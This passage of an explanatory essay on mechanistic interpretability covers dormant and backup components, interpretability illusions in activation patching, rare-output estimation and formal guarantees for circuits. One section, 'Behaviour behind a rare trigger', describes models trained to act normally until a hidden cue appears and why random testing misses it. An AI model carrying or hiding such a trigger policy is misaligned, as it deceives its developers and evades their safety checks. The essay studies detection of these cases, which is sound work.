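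Mueller anticipates the reply that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference even when others push the output the same way. When Mueller wrote in 2024, no one had found perfect overdetermination, in which removing any one cause changes nothing, in a large language model. Shone and Dunlap later found that a model's factual answer often stays the same after changes to a few neurons, but this doesn't establish perfect overdetermination, since each change may still lower the score for the right answer.

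Rushing and Nanda similarly argue that self-repair need not stop researchers from finding a circuit. Researchers only need to tell important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If a component's effect is 10 and the model compensates for 70% of it, the remaining effect of 3 still stands out among components with effects of 0.1. Rushing and Nanda add that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts and that borderline components may be missed. With the same 70% repair, an effect of 0.3 would shrink to 0.09 and fall below a cut-off of 0.1.

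The reply works better for main components than for their backups. Gong and colleagues tried standard importance scores on intact GPT-2 small, and the best of them ranked a documented backup above another head only 67% of the time. A score based on which heads are active together reached 93% without removing anything, almost as good as their own method. The heads it ranked highest were a poorer match for the documented backups when removed, but real backups evidently leave traces in the normal run that b does not.

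The evidence on self-repair has limited bearing on components that never fire. The backup heads have measurable activity, other uses and a partial effect on the task, so there is good reason to include them in an account of the indirect-object circuit. On inputs from 0 to 5, r has none of these, and removing any combination of components would not reveal it. Only experiments that switch r on could support including it.

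## Whether switching on an inactive component is a fair test

Injecting activity, as Mueller recommends, detects the rare unit r on inputs from 0 to 5, although none of those inputs produces the injected value. The experiment shows that r can affect the output. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows anything about how the network handles these inputs.

The same question arises for patches that copy values only from ordinary runs, because such a patch can also switch on an inactive component.

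### Patching along the sum of two directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units:

u = x,  d = 0,  s = x,  y = s + 2d.

The unit s carries the signal. The unit u also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call d dormant because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if an experimenter gave it another value.

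Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = −1, so the pair (u, d) is (1, 0) in the base and (−1, 0) in the source. Copying u alone doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on it, and copying d alone doesn't change the output because d is 0 in both. But distributed alignment search (DAS) can choose any direction, including one that points equally along u and d. A patch along that direction copies the sum u + d from the source, which is −1, and keeps the difference u − d from the base, which is 1. The patched pair is therefore (0, −1).

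| Patch from x = −1 into x = 1 | u | d | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u alone | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both u and d | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction u + d | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| s alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The patch on u + d uses the variation in u to push d to a value that it has on no input. The effect disappears when the patch copies both units in full. Because the last two patches give the same output, an experimenter who checked only outputs could wrongly conclude that u + d holds the network's copy of x.

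The two-unit network y = m + 10r has the same weakness. Copying r alone between inputs from 0 to 5 leaves r at 0, but patching along the direction (1, 10) in the plane of m and r changes it. Patching from x = 1 into x = 3 along this direction changes m from 3 to about 2.98 and r from 0 to about −0.198. The output is 2.98 − 1.98 = 1, the same as copying m would give. The outputs match for every base and source, so the direction has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, although 99% of the change in output goes through r. DAS therefore can't use the outputs to distinguish this direction from m.

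### The name-position signal in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers, which start in layer 9, a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to look for this signal between the two groups of heads, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

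They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model choose the wrong name. Their main measure was the share of the logit difference that the patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

The researchers also split each direction into two parts. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations have no effect on later layers. One part of an MLP direction lies in these dimensions, and the other is the part that the output weights pass on. For the residual stream, the researchers used the part that the name movers take as input.

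| What the patch copied | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the residual stream, the three patches broadly agree. In the MLP, patching one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Dropping the part of the direction that the weights ignore also removes most of the direction's effect, which is what would happen if that part supplied the variation and the part that the weights read passed it on. In ordinary runs, the ignored part separated the two name orders much more clearly than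 the part that the weights read.

The researchers then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights. They left the real MLP running and added only the difference that a patch made to the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. An MLP with random weights has not learned anything about names, so the effect seems to depend mainly on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons pick up much of what is in the stream, and some combination of them can write to almost any direction in it.

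They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because no earlier component can send the signal around a patch there. They also recommend checks beyond the final output, such as patching the whole component, removing the ignored part of the direction, and checking which components write to the direction in ordinary runs. The residual stream direction did well on the last check because only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values to it for the two name orders.

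These checks would not necessarily catch the direction (1, 10) in the two-unit network. The output weights are also (1, 10), so no part of the direction can be dropped without changing the output. Patching m and r together also gives the same output. The problem shows in the value of r after the patch, which is negative in the example above, although a ReLU unit can never be negative.

### Changing a fact in a layer that may not store it

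The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction in an MLP for each pair. Patching these directions often switched the answer from one fact to the other, while patching the whole MLP, or only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, had almost no effect on the answer. The difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output and about 0.4 with the part that does.

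ROME edits a fact by making a rank-one change to one MLP's output weights, and earlier work found that it succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues prove that, for any patch along one direction in an MLP, some rank-one edit has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant route, which may explain the earlier finding. A successful edit is thus not good evidence that the layer stored the fact, though this need not matter to someone who only wants to change the model.

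### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions exist, but see them as an ordinary part of how networks spread information over many neurons rather than as illusions.

The three-unit network shows what they mean. Let p = u + d and q = u − d. Since 2d = p − q, the output is

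y = s + p − q.

All three terms equal x on every input, so the network computes x + x − x. On this description, p carries x to the output just as s does, and q normally cancels it. Patching the value of p from the run on x = −1 into the run on x = 1 gives an output of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. No unit is dormant, because p and q both vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues considered this description and thought it unlikely for GPT-2. For it to be true, the MLP would have to contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel, and every other MLP between communicating components would need similar pairs. They also admit that calling the direction illusory depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units. The experiment with random weights supports their view. Whenever a layer has one disconnected direction and one dormant direction, their sum and difference form a cancelling pair,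 so finding such a pair doesn't show that training created it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. As they read it, a direction is illusory if it loses most of its effect when the part that later weights map to zero is removed. But activations on real inputs usually vary in directions that those weights map to zero, so a genuine direction could count as illusory. They calculate that even s does. In the order (u, d, s), the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the component of s along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the original effect.

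That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The original test patches the subspace that the vector spans, which rescales the vector to length 1, so s keeps its full effect. The supposedly illusory u + d does too, because a network with one output reads only one direction. Without rescaling, u + d keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than s keeps. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read 768 dimensions.

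Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. They add that a large fall in the logit difference can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 can remove half of the difference. But GPT-2 is not usually so close to a tie on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. A researcher looking for a circuit would notice a component with an effect of this size.

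Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may just return the source's answer. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

Both sides expect directions of this kind to be common in MLPs, and both found the name-position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of 70%. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. The two sides still disagree, mostly about what one can infer about a mechanism from a successful patch. Wu and colleagues take a high IIA as support for an account of how the network behaves under the chosen interventions. Makelov and colleagues want to know how the network reaches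 its answer when nobody intervenes.

### Activations outside the natural range

One safeguard is to keep patched activations close to those that real inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is difficult even for simple patches. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. They prove that some patch of this kind will produce a point outside the natural region for almost any shape of region, except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. They also found that DAS and two other common methods shifted language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

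Such a shift is harmless if, like u, it has no effect on the later computation. It may also be harmless if the patch changes only a number's size and later layers respond only to its sign. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

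Their example has four activations, z₁ to z₄, which feed three ReLU units. The network outputs "A" if the units' total is above 0 and "B" otherwise. The third unit computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄) and is 0 on all the natural activations. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation to turn it into an A.

| Activation | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Answer |
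|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The change produces the intended answer in both cases, but in one it works through a unit that class A normally uses, and in the other through a unit that no natural activation switches on.

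A shift can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. In an extension of the example, another input pushes the network towards a third answer, C. Normally, no value of that input below 1 produces C, but after the intervention the network switches from A to C once the input exceeds 0.75. The experimenter would miss this effect unless they tested a context where it appears.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS called the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch should leave one variable at value 1 and another at value 2, the loss penalises the patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations with those values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering IIA. In small synthetic networks, a modified version also helped the learned directions work on classes that DAS had not trained on.

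Grant and colleagues caution that smaller shifts don't rule out hidden pathways and that they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The average can also be a poor target. In the example above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units, so the network would output "B".

### Planting dormant pathways on purpose

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added dormant pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers can detect these cases. Each planted unit is a ReLU with a threshold slightly above the highest value that any test prompt reaches, so it is much like r and doesn't change the model's answers on those prompts. After each successful patch of the residual stream, they switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, the patch had worked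 through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect successes that came from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen measured how often a score ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation did this only 21% to 46% of the time, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A likely reason is that a planted unit lets a small change decide the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

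They had more success looking at what happens after the patch. Their test restricts each later MLP neuron to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, 82% to 100% of the preference disappeared. This result is partly by design, because restricting a planted unit to its normal value of 0 switches it off.

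Liu and Chen made a harder case by spreading the planted signal over 128 existing neurons and keeping each neuron within its usual range, so that only the combination was unusual. The score then fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. Other versions of the test that compare whole patterns of activity with natural ones did better in some models, but not reliably. The two-unit network can also have unusual combinations. On inputs from 0 to 6, m is sometimes 3 and r is sometimes 1, but never both at once.

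DAS often found the planted pathways when training could use them. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on these pathways when they pushed neurons out of range. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, but much higher in the larger models. In further runs on GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

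These results don't show how often trained models contain such pathways, because Liu and Chen built theirs to be strong. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the most important directions to see whether it would find another route. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes under the mildest restriction looked suspicious, but in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did. All the suspicious cases involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs, so they may not involve dormant pathways.

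The low rates are reassuring for patches of the residual stream, but they are weaker evidence about patches inside an MLP, where Makelov and colleagues found their illusory direction. The test also caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range, so it would miss most natural ones of that kind. A study of these models could now cite some evidence, though only for a few tasks, that patching activates no dormant pathway. This is one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want papers to state.

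### What a component could do and what it would do

The disagreement comes from the difference between injected values and reachable values, which the network can produce by itself. Injecting a value shows what a component could do with that value, but only a reachable value shows what it would do. Whether a value is reachable depends on which inputs and which kinds of damage we consider. The table uses the network y = m + b + 10r, which has a main unit (m), a standby unit (b) and a rare unit (r).

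| State | On inputs 0 to 5 | On any input | On inputs 0 to 5 with m removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | no | yes, at x = 6 | no |
| b = 2 | no | no | yes, at x = 2 |
| r = −1 | no | no | no |
| m = 3 and r = 1 together | no | no | no |

An experimenter can create all four states, and the outputs don't show which ones the network could reach on its own. Setting r to 1 adds 10 to the output and setting it to −1 subtracts 10, but only the first effect ever occurs without an intervention.

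Testing with injected values is enough to support claims about control. Someone who steers a model by adding to its activations also injects values, so the test matches the intended use, though it should cover the contexts in which they plan to steer. Injection is also necessary for showing that a component can never matter. In the three-unit network, patching u or d with values from the studied inputs has no effect, but injecting other values shows that d can change the output and u can't.

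To test a claim about how the network produces its answers on the studied inputs, the experimenter should use values that occur on those inputs, in combinations that also occur. The effect of injecting r = 1 at x = 3 is no evidence that r helps to produce the output of 3. To test whether b is a backup for m, the experimenter should remove m and let b respond, instead of choosing a value for b, because the claim is about the value b takes when m is gone.

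Claims about behaviour that nobody has seen yet need two kinds of evidence. Injecting an activation can show that an inactive component would cause a harmful response if it became active, but researchers must also show that an input can activate it. In a language model, that usually means finding a prompt that does so, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

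## Whether findings on the studied inputs hold for other inputs

Failing to find an input that activates a component is some evidence that such inputs are rare. If a component activates on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n independent random inputs all fail to activate it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a component that activates on one in a million inputs has about a 37% chance of staying inactive across a million random inputs.

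The same formula gives an upper limit on p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 makes p about 3/n, so if a component stays silent on n random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3 in n. Voita and colleagues ran over 20 million tokens through OPT, and by this rule a neuron that never fired there fires on less than one token in about 7 million. That could still be up to 150,000 times in a trillion tokens. The real limit is looser, because tokens from the same text are not independent samples. The rule also covers only one component at a time, and for it to hold for 10,000 silent neurons at once, the limit has to rise to about 12/n.

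More samples don't help if they come from the wrong distribution. The rare unit r = ReLU(x − 5) never fires on whole numbers from 0 to 5, however many a researcher draws, but it fires on 5 of the 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10.

### Trying a circuit on new inputs

Active components may also behave differently on other inputs. To test this, researchers can find a circuit on one set of inputs and run it on another. Makou and colleagues did this with their circuits for copying, a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, which varied roughly 150-fold, and extracted circuits for each band separately.

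Circuits from different bands had different edges but behaved similarly. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from noise in the extraction. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. Edges found only in one band's circuits also improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on that band.

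To test whether this procedure could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. When they applied the procedure to these models, they found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure.

Findings held up less well when the sentence pattern changed rather than the words. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges and matched different sentence templates. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. In one of their examples,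 a patch that used a circuit from another prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones.

Their main evidence is that the two circuits share almost no edges, and the copying experiment shows that such evidence can be misleading. But almost no overlap is a much bigger difference than 37% against 39%, so sentence patterns may well matter more than word frequency. A better test would run each group's circuit on the other group's sentences.

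*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located a circuit on problems in a numeric format and then measured its activity on problems in three verbal formats. Models that did not use the circuit on the verbal problems almost always failed them, but using it did not guarantee success.

### Circuits that survive changes to the data

Another approach is to keep only the components that don't depend on a few particular examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example with probability p, run a circuit-discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. The certified circuit contains only components with an estimated probability of selection above a threshold τ. They prove that these choices survive up to

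k = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. Their usual settings for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger datasets allow more.

The certified circuits often did better than ordinary circuits on unfamiliar inputs. On shifted prompts from a hard version of the indirect-object task, certification raised circuit accuracy in GPT-2 small from 85% to 91% with about the same number of edges. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%. The image result is hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness, since a circuit that scores so much higher than the network is not behaving like it. Each circuit is also built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class,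 so the crocodile circuit could get a perfect score by answering "crocodile" to every picture.

Stability doesn't help with silent components either. If someone adds x = 7 to the inputs 0 to 5, about 60% of the runs delete that input again, so r cannot reach the 95% it needs for inclusion. These deletions prevent a single example from changing the circuit, whether that example is odd or revealing.

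### Behaviour behind a rare trigger

A developer or an attacker can also make a behaviour rare on purpose. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave normally unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour that the cue triggered. Barez and colleagues cite this work to argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

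*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes further experiments in which models learned to follow different policies after different markers. The experiments illustrate how a model's behaviour might change on new kinds of task or at a different point in time. Most used explicit markers and one set of easy questions, and the researchers found it hard to make them more realistic in several ways at once. Such experiments show that a model can have a hidden policy, but they do not measure how often ordinary training produces one.

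Random testing has little chance of finding a specific cue. If the cue were four particular words in a row, and each word were drawn at random from a list of 10,000, only one four-word string in 10¹⁶ would match. The 3/n limit doesn't protect against someone who knows the cue, because they can use it every time. The mechanism that detects the cue may not contain any neuron that is silent in ordinary tests, since an unusual combination of active neurons can carry a hidden signal, as Liu and Chen showed with the pathways they planted.

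### Reading a component's weights

Researchers can sometimes work out from an inactive component's weights what it would do on other inputs. This is easy for r, which receives the input directly. In a deep network, a component's incoming weights apply to the outputs of earlier components, so researchers have to understand those outputs first.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the weights of a very small transformer, with one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Multiplying its weight matrices together gives a table of how much attention each number attracts. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the head attends mainly to the largest. A second table gives the head's output for each number it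 might attend to. For numbers above about 6, the strongest output is the number itself, so the head copies what it attends to.

The second table also shows that the head may not copy the largest number correctly when all four numbers are 6 or less, which happens on about one input in 7,000. A researcher can learn this without running the model on any such input.

In this model the main tables have 64 × 64 entries. One such table for GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, would have 2.5 billion entries, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Its tables would describe only how heads respond to raw tokens, before earlier layers had changed the residual stream. A reader would also have to separate rare mechanisms from interference weights.

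### Searching for an input that activates a component

A researcher can also try to construct an input that activates the component. For r, the search should follow the gradient of the pre-activation x − 5, because the gradient of the activation is 0 until x exceeds 5.

Text is harder to search because tokens can't change gradually. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes two methods of searching for inputs that make a model produce a chosen token. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to estimate which tokens help. It can miss outputs that depend on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The other changes one token of a complete input at a time, so it can account for such combinations.

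Each search could run the model up to 65,536 times, which was enough to beat random sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) write in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such searches often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs.

The same kind of search could target a hidden component instead of an output. It would probably work worst when the component responds only to an exact cue. If a component responds only when four words are all present, an input with three of them may look no more promising than an input with none.

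### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

For some purposes, it is enough to know how likely a bad output is. Wu and Hilton point out that if the probability is far below 1/n, a random sample of n inputs almost always contains no cases, and so can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing inputs from a distribution q in which the output is more common, and then correcting for the change:

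probability = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the output occurs, and 0 otherwise],

where p(x) is the input's original probability. Suppose one input in a million is a 6 and the rest are between 0 and 5. If a researcher makes half the sample 6s, each 6 has a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. If r fires on 50 of 100 draws, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002/100, or one in a million. This worked because the researcher already knew that 6 activates r.

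Wu and Hilton's alternative requires no triggering input. It collects the activations just before the model's final scores, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. If they aren't, the model may never produce some of the combinations.

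Wu and Hilton checked the estimates by running 4.3 billion random inputs through each model and choosing outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling usually did best. They are still interested in the activation-based method because it might work when no search can find an input that produces the output.

Parulekar and Liu avoid assuming independence by splitting a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At every step, their method keeps the activations closest to producing the output, copies them, and varies the copies in ways that leave them plausible. It then multiplies the steps' probabilities to get the estimate.

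Which activation-based method is better depends on the cost of different errors. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

On this measure, where lower is better, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Wu and Hilton's method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, so it can do better here. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost tied on the two-layer model.

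Both activation-based methods can count activations that no input produces, a problem also found with injected activity. The experiments also used single output tokens and mostly random strings of input tokens. Estimating the chance that a large model does something harmful would require a precise definition of the harm and a realistic distribution of inputs.

### Proofs that use an account of the mechanism

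A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. If x is between 0 and 5, then x − 5 is at most 0, so r is 0 for every number in the range, including fractions.

Proofs become harder when they depend on relations between components. For example, a network's weights might compute 1,000 × (a − b), where a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 5. A proof that uses only the two ranges has to allow for any result from −5,000 to 5,000, which is too wide to be useful. Understanding the mechanism can reveal that a and b are equal, and a proof that uses this fact shows that the result is always 0.

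Gross and colleagues use this idea in compact proofs, which establish a minimum average accuracy with much less computation than running every input. Each proof uses the researcher's account of the mechanism and assumes that whatever the account leaves unexplained takes the values that reduce accuracy most. An account that leaves more unexplained therefore gives a lower minimum. They tried the method on 151 trained versions of their transformer.

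| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the attention head and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs lose accuracy because small unexplained errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless even though the actual combined error was small. For proofs of a given length, bounds were tighter when the model fitted the simple account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof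 measures its simplicity.

A bound on average accuracy does not rule out rare failures. The 95.3% guarantee allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The guarantee would have to exceed 99.9999% to rule out a failure that occurs on one input in a million.

### Circuits proved faithful over a region

Verification can also rule out exceptions within a limited region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require a circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input within a distance ε of a given example. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then determines whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than δ.

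In the two-unit network, let the example be x = 4.8, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1. The circuit {m} matches the network exactly at 4.8, where r is inactive. But at x = 5.3 the network outputs 5.3 + 10 × 0.3 = 8.3, while the circuit outputs 5.3. The difference of 3 exceeds δ, so the proof fails, and r has to be in the circuit even though it is inactive on the example.

Hadad and colleagues started with a full network and removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passed verification. They compared this with the usual method, which tests the circuit on sampled inputs. All the verified circuits held over the whole region. The table shows the share of sampling-based circuits that also did, on four standard image tasks.

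| Task | Sampled circuits that held | Average components, sampled and verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet, images from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 180 seconds |

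Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find. On average, adding at most about three components made the circuits hold throughout the region, which suggests that sampling often missed components that matter for inputs just beyond the examples.

A second guarantee concerns the values given to components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to work for every set of values that those components take on inputs in the region, not just for zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this condition. The test is fair in the sense of the previous section, because the network itself can produce all of these values.

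Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose three components carry x₂, x₁ and x₁, each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Removing either copy of x₁ changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids keeping such unnecessary components if it enforces both guarantees together and if any values that components take separately can also occur together. The last condition is demanding and fails, for instance, when two activations are always equal.

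These proofs guarantee nothing outside the region. A small region around each photograph of a traffic sign does not include a new kind of sign, and a hidden trigger may look nothing like any example. Language adds another difficulty, because changing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning and may not be a small change to the numbers that represent it.

### Certificates for a stated distribution

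Statistical certificates need only samples, so they work on larger models, but they allow exceptions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the result of an intervention experiment as an estimate of an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average is within

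√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes this simple interval invalid. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results, and that narrow faster when the scores vary little. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour. Asiaee could certify at least 90% recovery after 102 tests and at least 95% after 357. For a circuit of only three heads, certifying at least 90% took 110 tests.

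How closely a simplified network matches the original depends heavily on the interventions used to test it, so a fidelity score means little without the distribution of those interventions. In a digit classifier, Asiaee reduced a layer of 512 units to the 256 whose activations varied most. When each of those units had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, the reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

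A narrow interval also cannot show that an explanation is complete. The circuit {m} omits r, yet more tests on inputs from 0 to 5 would only strengthen its certificate. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score reliably but does not establish whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

The guarantees that rule out exceptions have so far reached only small networks.

| Guarantee | Largest model in the experiments | Where a rare failure could remain |
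|---|---|---|
| Compact proof of average accuracy | A one-layer transformer with 8,320 weights | Among the inputs that the bound allows the model to get wrong |
| Circuit verified over a region | Small image classifiers | Outside the region |
| Circuit stable under changes to the data | GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters | Anywhere, since the guarantee concerns which components the method selects |
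| Certified average score | GPT-2 small | Among inputs or interventions too rare to affect the average |

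## Philosophers on parts that do nothing but change what would have happened

Philosophers also discuss parts that do nothing in a given case but would have acted if something else had happened. The best-known example comes from the debate over free will. Many philosophers held that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise, a claim called the principle of alternative possibilities. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that this principle is false because something can remove a person's alternatives without influencing what the person does.

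### Frankfurt's idle device

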